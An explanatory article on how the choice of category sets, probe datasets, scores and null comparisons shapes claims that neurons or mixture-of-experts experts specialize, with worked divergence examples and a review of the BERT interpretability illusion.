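# How the choice of categories shapes findings of specialization in neural networks

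## What a claim of specialization says and how it is measured

A neural network is a large set of simple arithmetic units that training tunes on examples. Nobody decides beforehand what each unit will do, so researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, try to work out afterwards what the parts do. Many of their reports claim that a particular part of the network specializes in a particular kind of input. The idea of specialization comes from neuroscience, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies it to artificial networks. Under that paper's account, a network is functionally specialized to the extent that a given function consistently uses the same limited part of it.

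A recent example concerns OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model (a program that predicts the next piece of a text). Each of its layers contains 64 parallel modules called experts, and only a few of them run for any piece of text. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reports that expert 3 in layer 4 works mostly in legal and patent documents.

To check that sentence, a reader needs five things: a unit, a category set, a probe dataset, a score and a null comparison.

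The unit is the part of the network that the claim is about, here a whole expert rather than a neuron inside it. The category set is the list of concepts into which the analyst sorts inputs, and in this case nobody wrote one down. Herbst and colleagues gave another language model 20 snippets on which the expert had been most active and asked for a one-sentence hypothesis. Its answer was terms and identifiers in legal, patent and formal citations. This category only partly overlaps with legal text, since a rental contract may contain no citations, and the reference list of a chemistry paper is full of formal citations but has nothing to do with law.

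The probe dataset, the inputs the analyst runs through the trained network, was two million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large public text collection. To score each label, Herbst and colleagues gave a separate model the label and 20 further snippets. The expert had been active in ten of them, and other experts from the same layer had been active in the other ten. The model judged which snippets fit the label. They summarized its answers as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of the expert's ten snippets that the model found. Most experts scored above 0.8.

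Whether 0.8 is impressive depends on the null comparison, the score expected if the unit had no relation to the categories. With ten true and ten false snippets, a scorer that marks every snippet as true gets 0.67.

Some labels failed the test. For one expert in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the labelling model generated the label "connecting words in philosophical, legal or logical propositions", which scored 0.30. When Herbst and colleagues read the snippets, they found that the expert responded to explanations and causal reasoning on any topic, technical or everyday. The label was wrong because the sample contained a few conspicuous names, such as Murphy's Law and Socrates.

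Auditors can use unit labels to monitor a model or trace a fault to a component. Engineers use specialization scores to steer and prune models. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used such scores to remove a quarter of the expert neurons from six models, which kept 91 to 98 per cent of their original performance.

### Neurons and experts

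As an input passes through a network, each layer receives a list of numbers and puts out another. These numbers are the activations. A neuron produces one of them by the rule

$$a_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot h + b_j)$$

where $h$ is the incoming list, $w_j$ and $b_j$ are numbers that training has set, and $\sigma$ is a simple function, for instance one that turns negative results into zero. The activation is high when the incoming list lines up with the neuron's weights $w_j$. In the convolutional networks that researchers use for images, one unit gives a whole map of activations, with a value for each location in the picture.

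In an ordinary language model every token goes through the same block of neurons in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many such blocks, the experts, plus a small router. The router computes a score for each expert, keeps the few highest, and turns those into weights $g_i$. Every other expert gets a weight of zero. The layer's output for a token $x$ is the weighted sum

$$y = \sum_i g_i E_i(x).$$

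Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 and keeps the two highest-scoring. The usual conversion, a softmax over the kept scores, gives the top expert's output a weight of 0.73 and the second expert's a weight of 0.27. Real layers have more experts. Mixtral-8x7B uses a quarter of its experts for each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 6 per cent.

"Active" is ambiguous for an expert, because the router may send it a token for which its output is close to zero. Herbst and colleagues therefore rank snippets by their largest value of $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, the size of what the expert adds to the model's running state. Zhou and colleagues score each neuron inside an expert, using the neuron's activation, the expert's routing weight and the length of the vector the neuron writes out. A count of routed tokens could rank the same experts differently.

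### Polysemantic neurons and learned features

A network's designers divide it into neurons and experts, but concepts need not follow those divisions. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. To an analyst whose categories included city names but not the other three, this neuron would appear to specialize in city names.

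The standard explanation is that networks hold more concepts than they have neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that, by the pigeonhole principle, the concepts cannot then each have their own neuron. To study how concepts can share neurons, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

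Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present, each neighbouring feature appears to be present at about 31 per cent strength (the cosine of 72 degrees). A threshold can filter out this interference as long as two features seldom occur together. Larger networks can represent far more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement superposition.

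It remains a hypothesis for large language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to take such mixtures apart. In its common form it turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$ and then rebuilds them:

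$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d.$$

Training penalizes the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$, and also penalizes large totals in $z$, so that only a few entries of $z$ differ from zero for any one input. Each entry is a learned feature. Training uses no category set. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses that the method needs only unlabelled activations, and reports features easier to interpret than those of comparable methods. Researchers use categories when they name the features. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this, either by finding the inputs that activate a feature most strongly or by pushing the model's activations along the feature's direction and observing what changes.

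*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder gives one of several possible decompositions of a model's activity. The analyst's choices therefore shape which features are found as well as how they are labeled.

### Overlap, divergence and probes

Most scores of specialization belong to one of three families.

Overlap scores compare the places where a unit responds most strongly with the places where a labelled concept occurs. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this for image classifiers, using pictures in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and so on. For each unit $k$ they set a threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed, and marked the image regions above it, $M_k$. They then compared these with the region $L_c$ that concept $c$ occupies, summed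 over the dataset:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}.$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this ratio of shared area to combined area exceeds 0.04, and it takes its label from the concept with the highest ratio. The cutoff is less lax than it looks. If a concept covers 5 per cent of the image area, a unit with no relation to it would score about 0.005, and a unit whose every strong response fell inside the concept would reach only 0.1. Bau and colleagues also tried a null comparison for a whole layer. They mixed its units by a random rotation, which leaves the information in the layer intact, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. They acknowledge that a unit will not score well if it matches a concept that the dataset lacks.

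Divergence scores suit experts, since an expert receives a stream of tokens that an analyst can sort and count. The question is how far the mix of tokens differs from the base rate, that is, from how common each category is whatever the expert does. Let $P_i(c)$ be the share of expert $i$'s tokens in category $c$, and $Q(c)$ the average share across all experts in the layer. Herbst and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their midpoint $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_i + Q)$:

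$$S_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P_i(c)\log_2\frac{P_i(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}.$$

The score is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If legal tokens make up 10 per cent of the layer's average and half of one expert's input, the score is 0.15. An expert with five times the usual share of legal text therefore scores near the bottom of the scale, and the scores are not percentages. An expert that has processed few tokens will score above zero by chance, so Herbst and colleagues simulate an expert that draws the same number of tokens at random from the base rate, and subtract its expected score.

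Some studies have no null comparison of this sort. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) scores experts by the relative difference between their average routing weights on Hebrew and English tokens, and counts scores between −0.1 and +0.1 as neutral. In a Qwen model, 56.2 per cent of the experts fall outside this neutral range, against roughly a quarter in a Nemotron model. The comparison between the models is informative, but the percentages depend on an arbitrary threshold.

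The last family uses probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a category from a network's internal activity, and its accuracy on new examples is the score. Herbst and colleagues limit the probe to $k$ neurons, choosing those whose average activation differs most between tokens in the category and other tokens. If the probe is accurate at $k = 1$, a single neuron carries enough information to predict the category. They found that probes at $k = 1$ were much more accurate on neurons inside experts than on neurons in ordinary models.

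Two features of the set-up favour that result. The study kept the best probe from any expert in any layer, so a layer with 64 experts supplied 64 probes to choose from, while an ordinary layer supplied one. It also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, which may be unbalanced between those in the category and those outside it. If nine in ten belong to the category and the sample isn't rebalanced, a probe that predicts the category for every token has an F1 of 0.95. A flexible probe can also learn a category largely through its own training, rather than by detecting what the network already represents. Researchers check for this by training the probe on random labels.

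### Responding to a category, carrying it, and being needed for it

"Specialized" can mean that a unit responds more to one category than to others (unit selectivity), that an observer can identify the category from the unit's activity, or that the network needs the unit to process that category. Researchers often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

These measures can disagree. A probe can reliably detect legal text from a neuron that fires on everything except legal text, even though that neuron responds least to law. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which an object's category could be read from much of the visual system, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorized the object. And a neuron that the network needs for every sentence is also necessary for legal text, even if it has nothing to do with law.

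Neuroscientists guard against that last confusion by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares B, and damage to another part does the reverse. The equivalent of damage in a neural network is ablation, which means switching a unit off to see what the network can no longer do. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied the test to small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, ablating the neurons selective for one of two unrelated tasks produced no dissociation (an index of 0.00). When they rotated the same activity and ablated groups of directions instead of neurons, the index was 0.37, and with a less constrained linear transformation it was 0.47. The two tasks did rely on separable groups of directions, but these did not correspond to any set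 of neurons.

In a simple network, the measures can agree. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two modules of 25 neurons, showed each module its own handwritten digit, and varied how densely the modules were connected to each other. They measured specialization by correlating each module's activity with the digits, by probing the module, and by ablating it. All three measures stayed low even when only about one in nine of the possible connections between the modules was in place, and they rose sharply together as the modules approached complete separation. This agreement is reassuring, but it may not hold in a language model, which has thousands of experts and neurons that can duplicate one another's work.

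The evidence on OLMoE's experts mostly concerns what they respond to. Herbst and colleagues also tested what experts contribute, using ten randomly chosen experts in each of three layers. They had a model write test sentences from each expert's label and calculated how strongly each expert's output pushed towards a chosen target word. On most matching sentences, the labelled expert was among the top eight contributors in its layer, and in 80 per cent of cases the router did not send it the sentences written for other experts. This measures what an expert contributes while it is running, but not what the model would lose without it, because other parts may compensate. Hu and colleagues note that this happens when researchers ablate attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens). Herbst and colleagues advise treating expert labels as tentative until ablations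 and tests on unfamiliar data support them.

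## A worked example: the same network under different category sets

The same unit can get very different specialization scores under different category sets. In a real network, it is hard to tell which score is misleading because nobody knows for certain what the experts do. In an invented network, we know the routing rule exactly, and readers can check the scores by hand.

### Two experts and three category sets

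This example uses 1,000 tokens of text, half from legal documents and half from biology papers. In each half, 250 tokens are words and 250 are punctuation marks. Real text has far less punctuation, but equal groups simplify the arithmetic.

The first layer has two experts, and its router sends each token to one of them. Expert A receives all the punctuation, and the other receives all the words. An analyst who sorts the tokens by subject will find that Expert A received 250 legal tokens and 250 biological ones. The whole text is also half legal and half biological, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the base rate is 0.

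Now suppose the analyst sorts the same tokens into words and punctuation. Expert A's distribution is $P = (0, 1)$, the base rate is $Q = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and the midpoint is $M = (\tfrac14, \tfrac34)$. The score is

$$S = \tfrac12\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{3/4}\Big] + \tfrac12\Big[\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/4} + \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/2}{3/4}\Big] = 0.311 \text{ bits}.$$

Both results are correct. Expert A does not specialize in either law or biology, but it specializes completely in punctuation. Reporting the first result as "Expert A is not specialized", without naming the categories, would be a mistake.

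Testing both category sets can still miss specialization. In a second layer, the router always sends legal words and biological punctuation to Expert B, and the other half of the text to B's partner. Expert B receives 250 legal tokens and 250 biological ones, so it scores 0 by subject. It also receives 250 words and 250 punctuation marks, so it scores 0 by token kind.

The rule becomes visible when the analyst crosses the two sets and uses the four combinations as categories. In the order legal words, legal punctuation, biological words, biological punctuation, Expert B's distribution is $(\tfrac12, 0, 0, \tfrac12)$ and the base rate is $\tfrac14$ for each. The midpoint is $(\tfrac38, \tfrac18, \tfrac18, \tfrac38)$, which gives

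$$S = \tfrac12\Big[\log_2\frac{1/2}{3/8}\Big] + \tfrac12\Big[\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/4}{3/8} + \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/8}\Big] = 0.311 \text{ bits}.$$

A token's subject and kind together determine whether the router sends it to Expert B, but knowing only one of them doesn't help predict this.

Crossing categories also has drawbacks. Experts A and B both score 0.311 on the four combined categories, so the analyst has to look at which categories each one receives to tell them apart. Each added two-way distinction also doubles the number of combinations, so ten distinctions produce 1,024.

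Expert B is a made-up example, but real experts may resemble it. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that experts typically handle a collection of narrow, unrelated features rather than one coherent subject. For each expert, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They generated a description of each feature and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single subject should have all 20 features in one cluster. On average, an expert's features fell in 10.8 clusters in one layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in one layer of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They also found that experts receive text from the different parts of the Pile roughly in proportion to their size, much as Expert B receives law and biology.

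The figure of 10.8 depends on the number of clusters, so it is not a count of the things an expert does. Random assignment would give 16.6 with 50 clusters and 8.8 with ten, and with ten clusters no expert could exceed ten. The experts' position between the two extremes is better evidence. Their features are more closely related than a random selection would be, but far too varied for a single subject.

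Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why training might produce such experts. First, unrelated features seldom occur together, so they interfere little when they share an expert, just as features can share neurons in superposition. Second, training usually penalizes uneven use of the experts. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to avoid the penalty. The second reason seems weak for OLMoE, whose batches contain four million tokens and probably cover many subjects.

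### Why finer categories never lower a score

Crossing the categories raised Expert B's score from 0 to 0.311, and could not have lowered it. Under the data-processing inequality from information theory, processing data cannot add information. Merging categories is a form of processing, so a merged set cannot give a higher divergence than the finer set it came from.

The proof is short. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the building block of the Jensen-Shannon score:

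$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}.$$

Suppose an analyst splits each category $c$ into parts $s$. Let $P(s \mid c)$ be the share of the expert's tokens in $c$ that belong to part $s$, and define $Q(s \mid c)$ likewise for the base rate. Then $P(s) = P(c)\,P(s \mid c)$, the logarithm of the product becomes a sum, and

$$D_{\text{fine}} = D_{\text{coarse}} + \sum_c P(c)\; D\big(P(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

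The added terms are Kullback-Leibler divergences, which are never negative. (Since $\ln x \le x - 1$, the sum $\sum P \ln(Q/P)$ is at most $\sum Q - \sum P$, which is at most 0, and the divergence is the negative of this sum.) So $D_{\text{fine}}$ is at least as large as $D_{\text{coarse}}$. The Jensen-Shannon score is the average of $D(P\,\|\,M)$ and $D(Q\,\|\,M)$, and merging categories merges the midpoint $M$ in the same way, so merging cannot raise this score either.

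It also holds for mutual information, which measures how much knowing a token's category reduces uncertainty about which expert received it. Mutual information is the average of the experts' Kullback-Leibler divergences from the overall mix of tokens, weighted by how many tokens each expert received, so it cannot fall if none of those divergences can.

The formula also shows that the score stays the same only when the expert's mix within every category matches the base rate. Expert B does not meet this condition because its legal tokens are all words and its biological tokens are all punctuation, while the base rate in each subject is half and half. Its divergence within each subject is 1 bit, and each subject supplies half of its tokens, so its total Kullback-Leibler divergence rises from 0 to 1 bit when the subjects are split into words and punctuation.

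A study might report an average score of 0.05 with ten subjects and 0.20 after splitting them into a thousand topics. This increase would not show that the experts specialize in narrow topics rather than broad subjects, because splitting the subjects cannot lower the score, whatever the experts do. Raw scores at different granularities are therefore not comparable.

In the extreme case, every token is its own category. Suppose a third layer's router sends a random 500 of the 1,000 tokens to Expert C. Expert C then receives all of 500 categories and none of the other 500, so it scores as high as the two experts that follow a rule.

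| Category set | Expert A: all punctuation | Expert B: legal words, biological punctuation | Expert C: a random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (2 categories) | 0 | 0 | below 0.001 on average |
| Word or punctuation (2) | 0.311 | 0 | below 0.001 on average |
| Both crossed (4) | 0.311 | 0.311 | below 0.001 on average |
| Every token separate (1,000) | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.311 |

Every category set is made by merging single tokens, so 0.311 is also the highest score that any expert with half of the tokens can reach. An expert with a smaller share has a higher maximum. If a layer's experts all receive equal numbers of tokens, the maximum is 0.55 for Mixtral-8x7B, which sends each token to two of eight experts. It is 0.72 for OLMoE (eight of 64) and 0.83 for Qwen3-30B-A3B (eight of 128). Sparser models can therefore score higher even if their experts divide the text no more neatly.

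The score also depends on the mix of tokens in the text. If only a tenth of the tokens were punctuation, Expert A could still take every punctuation mark and nothing else, but its divergence from the mix of tokens would be 0.758. Herbst and colleagues give every expert equal weight in the base rate, so in Expert A's layer the base rate would still be half punctuation, and the score would remain 0.311. Two analysts using the same tokens and categories could therefore report different scores for the same expert because they calculated the base rate differently.

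The inequality applies only to nested category sets, where each fine category lies wholly inside a coarse one. Subject and token kind do not nest, so Expert A's score can rise or fall when we switch from one to the other. Clusters from separate runs of a clustering program usually do not nest either. This is one reason a score can fall as the number of clusters grows, as it does for one OLMoE expert in Herbst and colleagues' published sweep over cluster counts.

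Geographers have known a similar difficulty since the 1930s, the modifiable areal unit problem, in which statistics about areas change with how the areas are drawn. UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, a reference article on geographic data, distinguishes changes of scale, where small areas nest inside large ones, from changes of zoning, where the number of areas stays the same and the borders move. Splitting categories is the equivalent of changing scale, and redrawing them is the equivalent of changing zoning. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, correlated population density with the Democratic share of the 2020 presidential vote inside each US state. The correlations ranged from nearly −1 to nearly +1, depending on the state and the type of area. Their extreme negative case, Idaho's congressional districts, is weak evidence because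 Idaho has only two districts and two points always lie on a line. Their reanalysis of a study of the Brexit referendum is stronger evidence. When they used larger regions than the original study had, exposure to imports no longer had a significant association with support for Brexit in some models. Merging areas can reverse the sign of a correlation, whereas merging categories can only lower a divergence or leave it unchanged. Lee and colleagues advise researchers to justify their choice of area on theoretical grounds, since agreement with one alternative map is little reassurance.

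### Chance differences in fine category sets

Chance differences from the base rate raise an unselective expert's score above zero, and Expert C's score of 0.311 is an extreme case. If such an expert's $N$ tokens are drawn at random from the base rate, its share of each category will be a little too high or too low. These errors do not cancel out, because divergence cannot be negative.

The expected size of the effect follows from a classical result that Agrawal (2022), in *Finite-sample concentration of the empirical relative entropy around its mean*, takes as a starting point. Measure the sample's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base rate with natural logarithms and multiply it by $2N$. For large samples, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with $k - 1$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is the number of categories. The mean of that distribution is $k - 1$. Dividing by $2N$, and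 by $\ln 2$ to convert to bits, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[D] \approx \frac{k-1}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits}.$$

With 100,000 tokens and ten categories, the expected divergence is 0.000065 bits, too small to mistake for specialization. With 5,000 categories it is 0.036 bits, more than 500 times as much, even though the expert has no preferences in either case. The approximation requires a reasonable number of tokens per category (here there are 20 on average), but Agrawal also cites a limit that holds for any sample size, under which the expected value is no more than 0.070 bits. Jensen-Shannon scores are inflated less because, for small differences, they are about a quarter of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The expected score with 5,000 categories is therefore about 0.009.

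By Agrawal's bound on the variance, the score of an unselective expert with 100,000 tokens and 5,000 categories has a standard deviation of at most 0.003 bits. Every such expert in a layer would therefore score close to 0.036 bits, and an analyst could easily mistake this noise for a mild preference that they all share.

Because the values cluster so tightly, though, even a small genuine preference can stand out. *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy* (2019) bounds the chance that a random sample's value is far above the expected value. In the same example, the bound becomes informative at 0.072 bits, and at 0.087 bits the chance is below one in $10^{38}$.

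With 1,000 categories, an unselective expert will have a raw divergence of about 0.007 bits if it has received 100,000 tokens, and about 0.144 bits if it has received 5,000. Ranking a layer's experts by raw divergence will therefore tend to put the least used ones at the top.

Subtracting the score of a simulated random expert, as Herbst and colleagues do, removes most of the problem but can also remove too much. If an expert's tokens fall in only 100 of the 5,000 categories, chance adds about 0.0007 bits, roughly as much as it would with 100 categories, so subtracting 0.036 bits hides some real selectivity.

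Dependence between tokens causes an error in the other direction. The formula and the simulated expert both treat each token as an independent draw, but neighbouring tokens usually come from the same document. Suppose an expert's 100,000 tokens arrive in 32-token passages, each on one subject. For an analyst who sorts by subject, the sample is equivalent to only 3,125 independent draws. With ten subjects, the expected divergence rises from 0.000065 to 0.002 bits, which is still small but is 32 times what the analyst would have subtracted.

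### When the preferred category is missing

More tokens will reduce the noise, but they cannot make up for a category the analyst left out. Suppose a layer has five experts that receive 200 tokens each. This time the text has 450 legal tokens, 450 from biology papers and 100 from recipes. Expert D receives all 100 recipe tokens, 50 legal tokens and 50 from biology papers.

With all three categories on the list, Expert D scores 0.147. Recipes make up half of its input but only a tenth of the text overall, so the analyst would call it a recipe expert. If the list contained only law and biology, the analyst's conclusion would depend on how they handled the recipes.

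A classifier that has to choose between the two subjects might put recipes under biology, since they mention plants and animals. Biology would then make up 75 per cent of Expert D's tokens, against 55 per cent of the text. The score would drop to 0.032, and the expert would get the label "biology", even though it receives less biology than the average expert in its layer. Biology papers supply only 25 per cent of Expert D's tokens, against 45 per cent of the text.

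Another option is to discard tokens that fit no category, which removes half of Expert D's tokens. The remaining 100 are evenly split between law and biology, like the rest of the text, so the score is 0.

Putting the recipes under "other" preserves the score of 0.147 here only because nothing else in the text belongs there. In a real collection, "other" would also contain poems and football reports, and by the data-processing inequality, merging these with the recipes can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Using an "other" category still has an advantage over discarding tokens, because the analyst can see that half of Expert D's input fits no category, compared with a tenth of the whole text. That difference is a good reason to read the tokens before naming the expert.

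Some real experts have preferences that few analysts would think to list. Herbst and colleagues describe one OLMoE expert that promotes the vocabulary of role-playing games, and another that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. A list of school subjects would include neither. Adding "games" to the list might not be enough to find the role-playing expert, because the tokens it receives are mostly common words such as "and" and "of", in passages about games. An analyst who sorted single tokens would file these words under grammar, but sorting whole documents could reveal the connection to games.

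The category can also be missing from the probe dataset itself. If the dataset contained no recipes, Expert D would receive only law and biology, in equal parts, and would score 0. The analyst would see no unlabelled tokens to suggest a missing category, and changing the category list would not help, because no recipe would have been run through the network.

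## A BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changes with the text it is shown

Expert D's speciality disappeared from the results when the probe dataset contained no recipes. In 2021, Google researchers found a related problem in a real model, BERT. Google released BERT in 2018, and it turns text into lists of numbers that other programs can use. Many of its neurons seemed to have a clear meaning on any one collection of text, but the meaning changed from one collection to the next.

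Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through the standard BERT-base model without further training. The sentences came from four corpora: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 sentences from a random subset of Wikipedia, and 198,085 from online novels. BERT puts a marker at the start of every input, and the researchers used the final layer's 768 numbers at that marker as the sentence's embedding, a numerical summary of the whole sentence. They treated each of the 768 positions as a neuron. For each neuron they studied, they read the ten sentences in a corpus with the highest activations.

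On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect song titles. The sentences that activated it most strongly asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples were about plans for a football stadium, a pilot who rammed a German bomber, and a record contract for the band Queen. All of them began with a date, and none concerned the meaning of a song. In the top examples from the novels, characters pulled a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

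The neuron did not change between corpora, and its activation depends only on the sentence, so a question about a Johnny Cash song would produce the same activation in any corpus. The corpus determines which other sentences the question is ranked against for the top ten.

### How often annotators found a pattern

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked neurons at random and had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. A pattern could be a topic, such as school districts, or a form, such as very long sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or chosen at random. Some of the sets came from random directions, which are mixtures of all 768 neurons with random weights.

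| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Neither found one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Across the four corpora, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. If 80 per cent of sets have a pattern, a neuron should have one in about 3.2 of the four corpora, so 2.5 distinct patterns would mean that most patterns appeared in only one corpus. The average of 2.5 is rough because it probably rests on fewer than 25 neurons. The counts for the separate corpora (5, 8, 6 and 6) add up to 25, which suggests that each set in the table is one neuron on one corpus.

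### Why the random directions matter most

The score of a sentence $x$ along a direction $r$ is the weighted sum

$$r \cdot x = \sum_{j=1}^{768} r_j x_j.$$

A single neuron's activation is the special case of a weighted sum of neuron activations in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Nothing in BERT's training would be expected to make a sum with random weights meaningful.

Annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions as often as in those for neurons, so a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no reason to think that BERT uses that neuron for anything in particular. In Bau and colleagues' image classifiers, by contrast, far fewer concepts had detectors after a random rotation of the units. Neuron 221's changing label alone would be a fairly mild problem, because the neuron might still have a definite role, with each corpus revealing a different part of it.

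However, the BERT samples, at 25 and 33 sets, are small enough that the true rate for neurons could be almost 20 percentage points higher than for random directions. Asking "Did you see a pattern?" is also a crude measure.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) made a more sensitive comparison in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They studied 12 fairly small language models, comparing one of them with each of the others. For every neuron in one model, they found the best-correlated neuron in the other, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 when they applied a similar random rotation to one model's neurons. The drop is tiny, but it occurred in every pair of models. Neurons also tracked linguistic properties better than random mixtures did, by 0.018 for grammar and 0.054 for ratings of how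 strongly a word evokes the senses. The best possible rotation did far better than the original neurons.

So individual neurons in these models are slightly more meaningful than random mixtures. Annotators answering yes or no about a few dozen sets would probably not notice such a small difference, so the two results are compatible.

Neither result applies directly to the neurons inside experts. Each of those neurons passes through the function $\sigma$ separately, which, as de Varda and colleagues note, distinguishes them by design from arbitrary mixtures. The BERT neurons and those in the 12 models are positions in a layer's output, where no such function applies.

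### Three proposed causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute what the ten highest-scoring sentences along an arbitrary direction have in common mostly to the geometry of the embeddings. BERT places similar sentences close together, and two sentences that are close in the full space must also have similar scores along any single direction. If their embeddings are a distance $d$ apart, their scores along a direction of length 1 differ by at most $d$, and along a random one typically by only about $d/28$ (28 is roughly the square root of 768). When a sentence is near the top of the list, its neighbours therefore tend to be there too, and they are often about the same thing.

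To test this, the researchers compared the similarities between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours with the similarities among the top sentences themselves. The overlap between the two was 0.026 for sets of sentences with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0004). They conclude that the patterns arise mainly from this local similarity. Since the overlap could in principle reach 1, these low values are better evidence that local similarity contributes to the patterns than that it is their main cause.

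Unusual sentences add to the illusion. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and a question about songs similar to one by Noel Gallagher was among the top ten for 40. The 1 per cent of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. Neuron 221 may therefore seem to respond to songs partly because questions about them, with their titles and nested quotation marks, are unusual inputs for BERT. But the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10 per cent of the questions, so outliers cannot be the whole explanation.

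The neuron shows a pattern within a corpus because sentences with nearby embeddings tend to be similar, and the pattern changes from one corpus to another because their sentences are embedded in different places. A simple linear classifier could tell from the embeddings which corpus a sentence came from, with high accuracy. Since each corpus occupies its own region of the embedding space, the sentence farthest along the neuron's direction in one region need not resemble the farthest in another.

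The remaining cause is annotator error. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets. Annotators who saw patterns too readily may have inflated the count of distinct patterns, but they cannot explain the gap between 80 and 14 per cent, because they did not know which sets were random.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics. A global concept has a direction along which mathematical sentences become more common from any starting point in BERT's representation space. A dataset-level concept has such a direction only within the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction that leads to more of them.

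Top-ten lists don't distinguish these well, so the researchers counted 915 tokens that were common in all four corpora. For each neuron, they divided a corpus into five equal groups by activation and checked whether each token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Five numbers in random order rise or fall steadily 1.7 per cent of the time (2 in 120).

Within a single corpus, between 23 and 30 per cent of the neuron-token pairs had a steady trend, far more than chance would produce. Only 1.9 per cent had one in all four corpora, and 1.6 per cent had one in the same direction in all four. A trend found in one corpus therefore appeared in the same direction in the other three only 5 to 7 per cent of the time. Weak but real trends can fail such a strict test by chance, so the true share of global trends may be higher.

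The few trends that held were probably real. Of the pairs with a trend in all four corpora, more than four in five had trends in the same direction, compared with the one in eight expected if the directions were unrelated. The tokens with the most trends were mainly grammatical ones, such as "can", "is" and "are", which suggests that BERT's global directions have more to do with the form of a sentence than with topics such as songs or battles.

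A neuron can respond to a global concept that isn't apparent from its top sentences. Sentences usually involve several concepts, so the top ten may share one that is unrelated to the neuron. If a direction mixes ten concepts, the top ten might contain one example of each, and the reader would see no pattern.

### The objection to reading only the top examples

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compare ways to score neuron labels. They agree that analysts should check labels on several datasets, and they believe the BERT illusion also arose because the researchers who studied the neuron read only its highest activations.

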